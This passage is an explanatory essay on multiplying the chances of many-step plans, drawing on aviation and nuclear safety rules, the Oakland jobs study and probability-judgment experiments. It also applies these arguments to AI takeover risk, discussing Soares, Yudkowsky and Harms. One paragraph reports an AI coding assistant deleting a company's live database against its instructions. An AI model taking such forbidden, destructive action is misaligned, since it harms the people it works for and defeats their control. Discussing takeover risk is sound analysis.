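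Those other rules matter because nobody can be sure that a calculation includes everything. With narrow exceptions, the FAA doesn't accept a design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, even if the manufacturer calculates that the failure is extremely unlikely. A calculated probability below one in a billion is also not enough if experience suggests that the failure can happen.

Even a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per hour adds up over a large fleet. If 1,000 aircraft of the same type each fly 60,000 hours, such a failure has a 6% chance of happening at least once. If 100 different failures were all exactly at the limit, the fleet would suffer about six catastrophes.

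The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) instead compares reactors with the dangers people already face. For an average person living near a nuclear plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents, and the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer. If other accidents killed one person in 2,000 each year, for example, the limit for prompt deaths would be one in 2 million. These objectives are a statement of policy and are not legally binding by themselves. *Implementation of the Safety Goals* (Chilk, 1990), a memorandum from the commission's secretary, explains that they were meant to define an acceptable level of risk and to increase public confidence.

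A plant operator cannot easily check a design against people's chances of dying of cancer, which depend on where the radioactive material goes and who lives there. NRC's *RG 1.174*, a guide for operators who want to change a plant, therefore lets them use two simpler measures: how often the reactor core would be damaged, and how often a large amount of radioactive material would escape before emergency services could protect the public. A change may raise these frequencies only slightly, and its benefits should be in proportion to the added risk, which is close to the reasoning in the stakes formula. The NRC also considers how successive changes add up, since many small increases could otherwise use up the failure budget.

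The commission also proposed a limit of one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation, but its staff found problems with turning this into a guideline (NRC, 1998). At the proposed limit, 100 reactors running for 40 years would together have a 0.4% chance of a large release.

### Reversibility and exposure matter more than the label

A rocket launch is an achievement chain, but its failure can be as irreversible as that of any safety chain. Challenger was built to carry people and cargo into orbit. When its seals failed, all seven people aboard died, a loss NASA could not undo by building another shuttle.

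Kremer's model helps show how a single launch differs from ordinary production. He rates workers by the average share of a product's value that survives their task. A worker rated 95% might ruin one product in 20 or reduce the value of every product by 5%. With ten such workers, the average product keeps 60% of its full value either way. Kremer assumes that firms care only about this average, which is reasonable for a company that makes thousands of bicycles. For a single mission, though, the kind of error matters a great deal. The mission is certain to achieve 60% of what it could have if every step reduces its value by 5%, but it has a 40% chance of achieving nothing if every step has a 5% chance of ruining everything.

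The model also assumes that a team has no backups. In Kremer's words, two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one. Small differences in skill therefore have large effects. Ten workers rated at 99% preserve about 90% of the value, compared with about 60% for ten workers rated at 95%. Kremer used this to help explain the large differences in wages and output between rich and poor countries. A firm that loses 40% of its output can still make a profit if it can keep producing and the spoiled goods harm nobody.

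Some safety failures are recoverable. The three-step plan for gas leaks, with steps that each work 90% of the time, misses 271 leaks in 1,000. If the plant is in an open field where the gas blows away, each missed leak may only waste some gas and require a repair, and the managers may reasonably accept that. If the gas collects near a furnace, even one missed leak may be too many, although the plan is just as reliable there.

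Ziegler made a similar distinction in the interview with Filan. He argued that AI systems must never put humanity into an irrecoverable situation by taking control, but that more recoverable failures might be acceptable at some low rate. He suggested expressing the stricter requirement as a very low chance of failure per action. The more actions the systems take, the lower that chance must be. For a 90% chance of no such failure in a billion actions, the chance of failure per action could be at most about 1 in 9.5 billion.

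Both kinds of chain can also occur in the same piece of work. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's AI coding assistant, which deleted a company's live database although its instructions forbade this. Writing software is an achievement chain, and modest reliability is enough because a bad first version usually does little harm. Keeping the database intact is a safety chain that runs alongside it, and it requires very high reliability unless the company keeps a recent copy of its data.

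### When doing nothing is also dangerous

The stakes formula assumes that doing nothing is harmless. Suppose instead that doing nothing leads to the same disaster with chance r, and that the plan, if it succeeds, prevents it. The plan is then better than doing nothing when:

P > (1 − r) × L/(L + B)

If the loss is 99 times the gain and doing nothing is harmless, the plan needs a 99% chance of success. If doing nothing has a 90% chance of ending in disaster, the plan needs only a 9.9% chance of success, so each of its ten steps needs to work only about 79% of the time. A surgeon reasons this way when offering a risky operation to a patient who will probably die without it.

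The lower threshold makes the plan worth trying but doesn't make it safer. A plan with a 10% chance of success ends in disaster 90% of the time. The decision also depends heavily on the estimate of r. If the true chance of disaster from doing nothing were 10% instead of 90%, the threshold would be 89%, and the same plan would raise the chance of disaster from 10% to 90%. People who agree about every step of a plan can therefore disagree about whether to carry it out if they estimate r differently.

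Planners usually have options besides acting now and doing nothing, such as waiting until the steps are more reliable. Suppose each of the ten steps currently works 80% of the time, which gives the plan an 11% chance of success. The disaster has a 2% chance of happening during a year's delay, but the planners could use the year to raise each step's reliability to 90%, which would give the plan a 35% chance of success. The chance of avoiding disaster would be 0.98 × 0.35, or 34%. Acting now is better than never acting, but waiting a year is about three times as likely to avoid disaster.

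## The view that plans with many required steps usually fail

Some political scientists, psychologists and AI researchers expect a long plan to fail even if nobody opposes it and no single step looks difficult. They argue that most plans have more necessary steps than the planners notice, and that people who judge steps one at a time overlook how the small risks add up. They also doubt that human decisions are often at least 99% reliable, as a long plan requires.

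### Seventy agreements in Oakland

The best-known example supporting this view is a jobs programme in Oakland, California, which Pressman and Wildavsky (1984) studied in *Implementation*, first published in 1973. In 1966 the Economic Development Administration, a US federal agency, promised about $23 million for public works in the city, including a marine terminal and an aircraft hangar. Officials expected the projects to create about 3,000 jobs, mainly for unemployed black residents. Three years later the agency had spent only about $3 million, and few people had found work through the programme.

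The usual explanations for failure did not fit, because the money was available and the federal agency, the city and the employers all said they wanted the jobs. Pressman and Wildavsky therefore looked at the ordinary decisions the programme needed. They counted 30 decision points where the programme could continue only if certain people agreed. Many of these points required several parties to agree, so the programme needed 70 agreements in total.

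Even people who supported the programme could delay it. Some were busy with other projects or felt no urgency, while others disagreed about who should be in charge or which legal procedure to follow. Some agreed but had no power to act. These obstacles were common, so Pressman and Wildavsky could assume that each agreement was likely and still show that the programme was unlikely to get all of them.

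They published the chance of reaching all 70 agreements for four levels of per-step reliability, treating the agreements as independent. Direct calculation gives slightly different results for three of the levels and a very different one for the fourth:

| Chance of each agreement | Published chance of all 70 | Direct calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.000000125 | 0.000000165 |
| 90% | 0.000644 | 0.000627 |
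| 95% | 0.00395 | 0.0276 |
| 99% | 0.489 | 0.495 |

If each agreement is 95% likely, the programme's corrected chance of completion is seven times the published figure but still below 3%. Even at 99% per agreement, the programme is slightly more likely to fail than to succeed. For a 90% chance of completion, each agreement would need to be about 99.85% likely, or about one refusal in 670 requests.

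In a passage quoted in *Can Implementation Work?*, Pressman and Wildavsky concluded that people should normally expect that "new programs will fail to get off the ground". Their book's subtitle includes the words *Why It's Amazing that Federal Programs Work at All*. They advised governments to keep programmes simple, since each step removed is one fewer chance for something to go wrong. They also advised them to think about how to carry out a policy while still designing it.

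Later events in Oakland fit the calculation less well. The port eventually opened both the terminal and the hangar. If each of the 70 agreements had been 90% likely and every refusal final, a programme like this would have been completed about once in 1,600 attempts. Most of the obstacles in Oakland probably delayed the work without ending it. A delay can still defeat a jobs programme, because people who are unemployed in 1966 need work long before a hangar opens in the 1970s. But multiplying the chances of agreement does not separate the chance that a plan finishes late from the chance that it never finishes.

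### Replies to the Oakland calculation

In 1982 the political scientist Elinor Bowen replied to Pressman and Wildavsky that probability theory also gives grounds for optimism. They had treated the chances as independent and multiplied them. Bowen also considered the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, and the chance of one agreement given that others have already been reached. From these she derived four tactics for officials: persistence, packaging several agreements together, starting a bandwagon, and cutting the programme down.

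The figures below, which are not Bowen's, illustrate what each tactic could do for a programme with 70 agreements that are each 90% likely.

| Tactic | Example | Chance of completion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 separate agreements, each 90% likely | 0.06% |
| Persistence | Officials ask once more after each refusal, with the same chance | 49% |
| Packaging | Officials combine the 70 agreements into 10 packages, each 90% likely | 35% |
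| Bandwagon | After the first 10 agreements, the other 60 become 99% likely | 19% |
| Cutting down | A smaller programme needs only 20 agreements, each 90% likely | 12% |

The tactics are stronger in combination. If officials had ten packages and could ask twice for each, the chance of completion would be 90%.

Each tactic depends on a condition that may not hold. Asking again takes time and helps only if the first refusal was not final. Packaging helps only if people are about as willing to accept the whole package as they would be to accept a single item. If a package contains seven independent agreements that are each 90% likely, it has a 48% chance of acceptance, and the chance that ten such packages are all accepted is still 0.06%. Packaging improves the odds by putting several decisions before the same people, or by letting each party accept something it dislikes in return for something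 it wants. A bandwagon can reverse if an early refusal makes others hesitate. Cutting the programme down may mean creating fewer jobs.

Bowen's reply therefore keeps the multiplication but changes its inputs. Officials can influence both the number of agreements and the chance of each, so an initial count of 70 partly reflects how they have organised the programme. Pressman and Wildavsky's advice to simplify rests on the same idea.

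Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, questioned whether the calculation could support any general conclusion. After testing how sensitive it was to its assumptions, he concluded that the apparent proof depended on those assumptions and on the computations, that the probabilities had no empirical basis, and that the model fitted only one special case of how governments carry out policies.

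The most damaging of these criticisms is that the probabilities lack evidence. Raising the probability of each agreement from 80% to 99% makes completion about three million times more likely, so the result depends almost entirely on a number that nobody measured. It also depends on how the steps are counted. If the parties at each decision point always agreed or refused together, the programme would have 30 steps instead of 70, and at 99% per step its chance of completion would be 74%.

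Alexander also suggested that successful programmes may require organisations to depend on one another, which complicates the advice to involve as few organisations as possible. An agency that will need the port's help next year has a reason to consent now, so dependence between organisations can add a step to a plan while making other steps more reliable.

Later research moved further from counting agreements. In *The thesis of incongruent implementation*, Hupe (2011) revisited Pressman and Wildavsky's work and reviewed what researchers knew about the factors that come between a government's intentions and its performance. With this approach, researchers investigate the link between a programme's design and its results case by case. The Oakland study remains good evidence that a programme can stall without serious opposition. To find out how often programmes with 70 required agreements fail,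 researchers would need records of many such programmes, including those that went smoothly and that nobody wrote a book about.

### Why people expect long plans to work

If long plans usually fail, their supporters need to explain why people keep adopting them. One explanation comes from experiments on how people judge a series of events. In Maya Bar-Hillel's *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), people chose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of such events. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, described the bets with bags of red and white marbles, in which the person puts each marble back before drawing the next:

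| Bet | Red marbles in the bag | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Draw red once | 50% | 50% |
| Draw red seven times in a row | 90% | 48% |
| Draw red at least once in seven tries | 10% | 52% |

Most people preferred betting on seven reds in a row to betting on the single draw, and preferred the single draw to at least one red in seven tries. Both times they chose the less likely event. Drawing seven reds in a row is as likely as the success of a seven-step plan whose steps are each 90% reliable, and drawing at least one red in seven tries is as likely as that plan's failure, at 52%. People therefore overestimated the plan's chance of success and underestimated its chance of failure. The chances in each pair of bets differ by only about two percentage points, so the wrong choice would cost a gambler little, and the choices don't measure how large people's errors were.

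Tversky and Kahneman explained the error by *anchoring*, the tendency to start from an initial number and adjust it too little. Someone who hears that each draw has a 90% chance starts from 90% and does not come down far enough. In another experiment, high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and gave a median estimate of 2,250. A second group saw the same numbers in ascending order and gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students seem to have multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted too little for the rest.

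Tversky and Kahneman thought that this bias was especially important in planning. A new product succeeds only if each of a series of events occurs, so people will be too optimistic that it will succeed or that the project will finish on time. People will also underestimate the risk that a complex system, such as a nuclear reactor, will break down because one of its many essential parts fails. Tversky and Kahneman inferred this from gambles and estimates and gave no figures from real projects.

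In the same report they described a bias that can work in the opposite direction. People judge the risk of an expedition by imagining difficulties it could not cope with, and a vivid list of these can make the expedition seem extremely dangerous even if each one is unlikely. Thinking only about a project's goal may thus make a manager too optimistic, but a critic who has just read a list of 70 things that could go wrong may be too pessimistic.

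*Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013) later measured how large the overestimate can be. In the study, 29 students at the University of Basel saw five boxes on a screen, which held solid and striped marbles in varying proportions. The students watched the computer draw 40 marbles from each box, in exactly the box's proportions. They then estimated the chance of drawing a certain kind of marble from one box, and the chance of drawing certain kinds from two boxes together. Most had taken a statistics course, and more accurate answers gave them a better chance of a bonus.

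The students' estimates were too high by an average of 0.03 for single draws and 0.18 for joint draws, so a joint event with a true chance of 40% might receive an estimate of 58%. After the students had watched another 40 draws from each box, they ranked the joint events more accurately, but their estimates were still too high by 0.17. In about half the cases, they rated a joint event as more likely than one of the two draws that made it up, although a joint event can't be more likely than either of its draws.

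Nilsson and colleagues proposed that most of the students were averaging the two chances instead of multiplying them, with more weight on the lower one. In their model the lower chance has a weight of 0.8:

Estimate = 0.8 × lower chance + 0.2 × higher chance

For draws with chances of 50% and 80%, the model gives 56%, while the correct answer is 40%. The model explains why the students could rank joint events fairly well and still overestimate them. A pair of likely draws gets a higher average than a pair of unlikely ones, but an average can't be lower than the smaller of its two numbers. In the first round, the model predicted the estimates of 14 of 19 students better than multiplication did. That comparison left out ten students whose answers were too inconsistent. In the second round, it did so for 13 of 21, a lead small enough to be due to chance.

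The V-1's engineers had made similar mistakes. They first forecast that the missile would be as reliable as its weakest part, and then that it would be as reliable as its average part. The weighted average falls between those two forecasts.

In a second experiment, with 41 students, Nilsson and colleagues tested whether people average because multiplying from memory is hard. About half of the students could see their own estimates for the single draws written on the boxes while they judged the joint draws, and the others had to remember them. Students who relied on memory overestimated by 0.20 on average, compared with 0.08 for those who could see the numbers. Averaging predicted the estimates better than multiplication did for 18 of the 21 students who relied on memory, but for only 10 of the 20 who could see the numbers.

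The written numbers helped only some students. By the last round, eight of the 20 students who could see them made the mistake of rating a joint event as more likely than one of its parts in fewer than 10% of cases, while six made it in more than 90%. Students who already tended to multiply probabilities became more accurate. Those who tended to average them did so more consistently, and so made the mistake more often than similar students without the numbers. Writing down the reliability of each step is therefore useful mainly to planners who know how to combine the figures.

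The experiments are most relevant in practice to people who judge a plan by its general impression. Their error probably grows with the length of the plan, because adding equally reliable steps does not lower the average reliability. In the earlier example of 24 independent steps that each work 95% of the time, the average is 95%, but the chance of success is 29%. The claim about longer plans is an extrapolation, since Nilsson and colleagues tested only pairs of events.

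The marble draws also differed from real plans in two important ways. The students could learn the true odds, and a draw from one box had no effect on a draw from another, whereas the steps of a real plan often succeed or fail together. If two steps each work 90% of the time and always fail together, averaging gives the right answer, 90%. Nilsson and colleagues noted earlier suggestions that people average because it works well in many situations.

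Overestimation alone also cannot show that long plans usually fail. If managers think a plan has a 95% chance of success and the true figure is 80%, they are too optimistic, but the plan will still probably work.

### Soares on surviving advanced AI

In 2022 Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, argued that humanity will survive artificial general intelligence (AGI) only if many things go right. AGI means AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's. Soares thought there was a more than 90% chance that it would ruin humanity's future within the lifetimes of people now alive. He argued that disaster is what happens by default, in reply to readers who thought such a specific disaster would require a long series of things to go wrong.

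Soares divided what must go right into three groups. The first is the state of the world. There must be some way to use early AGI to prevent a disaster, a leading developer must adopt it and have enough time to carry it out, and governments must not get in the way. The second is technical. Researchers must solve *alignment*, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals that people intend. The third is the developer itself, whose staff must care about alignment and be organised well enough to act on that concern. Soares left out misuse of a well-aligned AGI because he was fairly optimistic about that risk if everything else had gone well.

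Soares called the list a toy model, and it is not a strict chain. He accepted that a very good technical solution might make up for poor coordination between countries or within the developer. Humanity might also avoid the problem in another way, such as by first learning to run detailed copies of human brains on computers, though he was pessimistic about the alternatives he knew of. The argument also assumes that an AGI with the wrong goals could defeat humanity. If people could sometimes contain such a system, some items on the list would be helpful but not necessary.

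Soares also anticipated the objection that he was committing the reverse of the multiple-stage fallacy. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky gave that name to making an outcome look unlikely by splitting it into many stages and multiplying estimates that are too low. Soares agreed that the problems he listed are correlated. A civilisation that can solve one is more likely to solve the others, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances. He said that however many problems he listed, the chance of survival could not fall below the chance that he was wrong about humanity's competence.

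Suppose, using invented numbers, that humanity must get ten things right to survive. There is a 10% chance that it is competent enough to get each one right 99% of the time, and a 90% chance that it gets each right only 30% of the time. Taken separately, each item has a 37% chance of going right, and multiplying ten such chances gives about one in 21,000. The actual chance of survival is 9%, nearly all of it from the case in which humanity is competent. With 20 items, the product falls to about two in a billion, while the chance of survival falls only to 8%.

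In this example, survival is unlikely mainly because humanity is probably not competent, and the length of the list matters much less. Soares gave the same reason for remaining pessimistic after conceding the correlation. His main evidence was the US government's response to COVID-19. By his account, federal authorities banned private testing, confiscated protective equipment that states had bought, and warned citizens not to use such equipment. He added that few AI researchers worked on alignment and that most who did were not, in his view, attempting the hardest parts. He doubted that a minor AI disaster would make people act sensibly, since a pandemic had not.

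During the pandemic, however, the same government also helped pay for vaccines that companies developed, tested and began to distribute within a year. A country can evidently be competent at one part of a problem and incompetent at another, so its record elsewhere makes it hard to predict how it would handle AGI. Soares said his argument would collapse if humanity rapidly became much more competent about AGI than it appears to be about everything else. In the ten-item example, someone who thought humanity had a 50% chance of being competent would put its chance of survival at 45%, five times as high, without removing anything from the list.

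## The view that multiplying the steps understates the chance of success

Critics of multiplying the steps accept the arithmetic but distrust the probabilities people put into it. In a Facebook post in March 2016, Yudkowsky argued that the multiple-stage fallacy can make almost anything look improbable if the list of stages is long enough. He said this happens because people ignore what success at the earlier stages would teach them about the later ones, overlook other routes to the outcome, and avoid probabilities close to 100%.

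### Silver's six stages

Yudkowsky's main example was an August 2015 forecast by Nate Silver, a statistician known for predicting US elections, that gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on a website that explains technical ideas, lists the forecast's six stages. Trump had to get through the early free-for-all among the candidates, heightened scrutiny, the first votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the narrowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame at the party convention. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each stage, and six 50% chances multiply to 1.6%.

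By March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. If he had a 50% chance of passing each of the two that remained, his chance of winning the nomination would have been 25%. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, put it at 74%, and he went on to win. Yudkowsky calculated that the market price implied roughly a 90% chance of collecting enough delegates and then an 80% chance of winning at the convention. He pointed out how overconfident those two numbers would have sounded without a market to back them up.

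One surprising result can't show that 2% was wrong, and Yudkowsky accepted that a low forecast might have been reasonable in 2015. He objected to the idea that Trump, after passing four stages, would still face even odds at each of the last two. Silver seems to have moved away from his original calculation before Trump got that far. David Z. Morris (2016) reported in Fortune that Silver put Trump's chance at 12 or 13% in early January, before any state had voted. At least four stages remained, and a 50% chance at each of four stages would give only about 6%.

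The number of stages may not have been the main problem. The Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* (2016) criticises Silver's website for committing early to the six-stage theory, and argues that observers could have recognised Trump as a serious contender at some point between July 2015 and January 2016. Silver's 50% figures were personal judgments, and a forecaster who had paid more attention to Trump's lead in the polls could have given the same six stages higher probabilities.

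### What each success reveals

People often estimate a later step's chance of working from what they know today and forget what they would learn if the earlier steps succeeded. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had judged Trump's chances of collecting delegates as they looked in 2015, not as they would look after a series of victories.

Suppose a plan has ten steps, and the planners think they are equally likely to live in a competent world, where each step works 99% of the time, or an incompetent one, where each works 80% of the time. The plan succeeds 90.4% of the time in the competent world and 10.7% of the time in the incompetent one, so its overall chance of success is the average, 51%. Raising the average reliability of a step, 89.5%, to the tenth power gives only 33%.

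The two answers differ because every success makes the competent world more likely, and with it the success of the next step:

| Steps that have worked so far | Chance that the world is competent | Chance that the next step works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 89.5% |
| 1 | 55% | 90.5% |
| 3 | 65% | 92.4% |
| 5 | 74% | 94.1% |
| 7 | 82% | 95.5% |
| 9 | 87% | 96.6% |

Multiplying all ten of these rising chances gives 51%. The planners who got 33% were right to multiply, but they used a number that was correct only for the first step. Their error would be larger in a longer plan. With 24 steps, multiplying the average gives 7%, while the real chance is 40%.

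The error can be large, as with a jar of sweets that are all red, all green or all blue, each colour being equally likely. The chance that the first sweet is blue is one in three, and the chance that the first 100 are all blue is also one in three, because all the sweets are the same colour. Multiplying one-third by itself 100 times would instead give a number with 47 zeros after the decimal point.

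Allowing for this kind of dependence can more easily raise a plan's estimated chance of success above a tiny figure than raise it to a high target. In the ten-step example, the plan has only a 90.4% chance of success even in the competent world. To reach a target of 90%, the planners would have to be about 99.5% sure that they were in that world.

Some successes are also weaker evidence than others. A team that fixes one problem after another has shown that it can fix problems it has noticed, but also that problems keep arising before it notices them. If the plan's last step is to prevent a problem that has never appeared, this record may make success at that step look less likely. A team that prevented every earlier problem gives better grounds for confidence.

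Even people who know that they should allow for earlier successes may not adjust enough. Yudkowsky thought that imagining a surprise changes people's beliefs much less than experiencing one. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) argues that multiplying stages gives systematically low answers, mostly for this reason. The essay compares the forecaster to a trader who loses money on Microsoft shares on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday. On Thursday the trader should hesitate to bet against the market's price for Boeing, even without knowing what was wrong with the first three trades. A forecaster who imagines being wrong about three stages should likewise trust their own view of the fourth less. The essay expresses only about 75% confidence in these claims and reports no good evidence from actual forecasts.

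### Other routes and cautious numbers

Multiplication also understates the chance of success if the plan can succeed without one of the listed stages. Arbital points out that Trump collected so many delegates that the convention fight in Silver's sixth stage never took place. Suppose a majority of delegates would have won him the nomination outright, and he would have faced a fight only if he fell short. With a 50% chance at each stage, his chance of the nomination was then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%, three times the 25% he would have had if both stages were required. This is almost exactly the market's price, though probably by coincidence. Yudkowsky didn't think overlooked routes had played a critical role in Silver's forecast.

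Yudkowsky was more worried about people's preference for moderate numbers. Someone who never feels comfortable going above 80% can't give a ten-step plan more than an 11% chance, whatever the evidence. He thought readers who had learned about overconfidence were most at risk, because they know that predictions made with 90% confidence often fail and so avoid making them. A critic can use this tendency to make a plan look bad by listing more steps.

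The same habit can make survival look unlikely over a long period. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, imagines someone estimating, one year at a time, whether humanity will survive superintelligent AI for the next hundred years. The person knows nothing specific about 2093, so a 99% chance of survival seems reasonable for that year, and for every other year. Multiplying these chances implies a 63% chance of disaster within the century. For a 90% chance of surviving the century, each year's chance would have to be about 99.9%, and few people have an intuitive sense of how that differs from 99%.

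### A dialogue about 24 changes

A fictional dialogue between Doomimir, a pessimist, and Simplicia, an optimist, applies Yudkowsky's criticism to AI safety, including to an argument much like Yudkowsky's own. Doomimir argues that humanity will face a "first critical try" when AI becomes too strong for people to correct. He thinks nearly all the AIs that seemed well behaved while weaker than humans would kill people once they were stronger. Developing AI gradually would not remove this danger, he argues, because AI would still become too strong to correct.

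Simplicia accepts that the risk is real but asks why it must be high. She argues that training favours simple patterns that tend to carry over to new situations, and that developers can test and correct an AI while it is still weak. She adds that engineers on land build machines that work in aeroplanes and submarines. Doomimir asks whether the machines would also work in space or inside the sun. He supposes that 24 things change between the time when people can correct an AI and the time when they can't. Even if the developers foresee and prepare for 18 of them, he argues, some of their solutions will fail on first use, and they will have no solution for the other six.

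Simplicia objects that this looks like the multiple-stage fallacy. Suppose the true chance of success is 90%. Someone who splits success into 24 parts, gives each a 95% chance and treats them as independent will get 29%. To get 90%, they would have to give each part 99.6%, which sounds absurdly confident. Simplicia takes this as a clue that the parts aren't independent and that splitting the question this way was a mistake. Programs that make pictures people enjoy already exist, but the same method could be used to argue that nobody will ever build one, because it would have to learn what hands look like, what birds look like and which colours go well together. Simplicia asks for a version of the argument that doesn't need 24 independent things to go right. Doomimir calls this a stupid question, and the dialogue ends without an answer.

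Simplicia's calculation shows only that 29% and 90% can't both be right, and the 90% was an assumption. If the 24 changes are separate, each solution must be 99.6% reliable for the plan to have a 90% chance of success, however extreme that sounds. Missile and aircraft engineers have had to meet stricter requirements.

The comparison with picture-making programs also leaves out Doomimir's main worry, which is that developers may not get a second attempt if an AI that people can no longer correct turns out to be dangerous. The developers of picture-making programs were working on an achievement chain, so they could try again. They reached today's programs through many bad versions, and a badly drawn hand does no serious harm.

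The six unforeseen changes are the hardest part of Doomimir's argument to answer. If each had an even chance of being harmless, independently of the others, all six would be harmless only 1.6% of the time, even if the 18 prepared solutions were perfect. Simplicia could reply that the six probably depend on one thing, such as whether the training method makes good behaviour carry over to unfamiliar situations. All six changes may be harmless if it does, but several may be dangerous at once if it doesn't. The chance of success would then be close to the chance that the training method does this, and the number of changes would hardly matter. Soares conceded a similar point about correlated problems but remained pessimistic because he doubted humanity's general competence.

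### The case for forecasting in stages

Yudkowsky recommended never using the method. His criticisms don't support going that far, because the general rule is a fact about probability and gives the right answer whenever the numbers are right. It is still unsettled whether people estimate better when they break a plan into stages or when they don't.

Yudkowsky had called Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that each of his figures was already conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. His figure for the cryonics company going out of business, for example, covered only cases in which society had not collapsed first. He had also considered what earlier successes would imply about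 later steps. If technology had advanced far enough to simulate a frozen person's brain, computers would probably be cheap, so he gave a low chance to the simulation costing too much to run.

Kaufman had looked for other routes and found none that mattered. He thought the chemicals used in freezing were so toxic that reviving the body itself had less than a 0.1% chance of working. He admitted one real error in his first version, where several categories for "other" problems added up to a 75% chance of failure, and he corrected it in a later version. He also denied being a motivated sceptic, since he had wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance what probability would persuade him to sign up.

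A commenter on Yudkowsky's post used Kaufman's figures to show how hard it is to make every estimate properly conditional. Those figures implied about a 3% chance that a person would be frozen and kept frozen without something going wrong. If that did happen, one likely explanation would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make somebody more likely to develop the technology for revival. Kaufman had about 30 probabilities, and each would need adjusting for many possibilities like this. Kaufman agreed that this was a real weakness and a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

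He still thought that stages usually help. Businesses use them to predict what share of potential customers will get through a series of steps and buy something, and in his experience this works much better than guessing the final share directly. But a business can often count how many people who completed one step also completed the next, which gives it the conditional figures it needs. Nobody has comparable counts for superintelligent AI. Another commenter on the post, who had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used stages "all the time".

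There is little experimental evidence on either side. The writer niplav (2024) quotes a 2006 review that found surprisingly few studies comparing forecasts made in parts with forecasts made as a whole. The review also warned that splitting a question can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole or if forecasters tire of answering many questions. niplav then tested GPT-4, an AI model from 2023, on 100 questions from a forecasting website. The model either gave a probability directly or listed the necessary conditions, estimated the probability of each given the previous ones, and multiplied the estimates. The multiplied forecasts did better, scoring −0.206 compared with −0.439 for the direct ones, on a scale where zero is perfect. niplav had been 75% confident that the direct forecasts would do better.

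The result is weaker evidence for multiplication than it looks, because the direct instructions told the model to give only a number, while the other instructions let it reason first. niplav thought that multiplying probably pushed the estimates towards zero, but that thinking more carefully about each question more than made up for this. Lower estimates would also have improved the score if most of the answers were "no".

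*Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024) reports an experiment in which people forecast an opponent's choice either directly or by making separate judgments, which the researchers then combined. Combining judgments seemed to work better on difficult questions, but one method of combining them produced forecasts that were too extreme and usually less accurate than the direct ones. The judgments were not successive stages of a plan, so the study supports splitting up hard questions in general more than it supports multiplying probabilities along a long chain of steps.

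### Lists that make failure look likely or unlikely

A critic can make the opposite error by listing ways for something to happen and adding up their chances. Suppose someone thinks of 20 ways a plan could fail and gives each a 5% chance, because 5% sounds small. If the 20 are independent, the plan has a 64% chance of failing. If the true chance of each is 0.5%, the plan has less than a 10% chance of failing. Kaufman gives the example of someone who puts the chance of war at 50%, and also gives 50% each to war with Russia and war with China. Unless the two wars would always happen together, the three estimates are inconsistent.

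For a safety plan, the choice of list can decide which side the error favours. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares that predicts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligent AI with present methods. He divided the disaster into five stages, each conditional on the earlier ones:

| What must happen for the disaster | Bentham's Bulldog's estimate |
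|---|---|
| People build superintelligent AI agents | 90% |
| Ordinary training fails to align them | 30% |
| Better alignment methods fail too | 30% |
| People don't shut the AIs down after a near miss | 40% |
| The AIs are able to defeat humanity | 80% |

These estimates multiply to 2.6%. Harms quotes them in his reply to the review and agrees that reasoning in stages is sometimes useful, but he argues that calling the numbers conditional doesn't make them so. If ordinary training has failed, alignment is probably harder than Bentham's Bulldog expects, so better methods are more likely to fail too. As an invented example, raising the third and fourth estimates to 60% each would triple the result to 7.8%.

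Harms also names several routes to disaster that the list leaves out, so the 2.6% estimate covers only one kind of disaster. People could use an obedient AI to do something terrible, which Bentham's Bulldog separately gave an 8% chance. One rogue AI could do great harm even if most others were well behaved, or humans could lose control gradually.

Soares lists what must go right for humanity to survive, while Bentham's Bulldog lists what must go wrong for it to perish. A long list of requirements makes an outcome look unlikely, so each list makes the outcome its author expects look like the normal one. Bentham's Bulldog's five stages can also be seen as five backups, any one of which could prevent the disaster. A common cause of failure would then make them worth much less than their separate success rates suggest.

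### Why people both overrate and underrate chains

In the experiments on joint events, participants overestimated the chance that several things would all happen, while Yudkowsky warned that people underestimate it. Both can be right, because the participants judged the joint event as a whole and Yudkowsky was describing people who estimate the parts one at a time. Suppose a plan has 24 independent steps that each work 99% of the time, so the plan succeeds 79% of the time. A manager who judges the plan by its general quality may expect it to succeed about 99% of the time. A cautious analyst who gives each step 95% and multiplies will expect 29%. Telling the manager to multiply would help only if they also had good estimates for the steps.

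Some of the apparent overestimates may be sensible outside the laboratory. Suppose a burglar has a 90% chance of picking each of ten locks on a safe. If the locks are independent, the burglar opens all ten 35% of the time, and most people would probably guess higher. But anyone who had watched the burglar open nine real locks would conclude that the burglar was an expert and expect the tenth to open too. This reasoning doesn't apply to the marble experiments, which involved no skill.

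### Testing a breakdown

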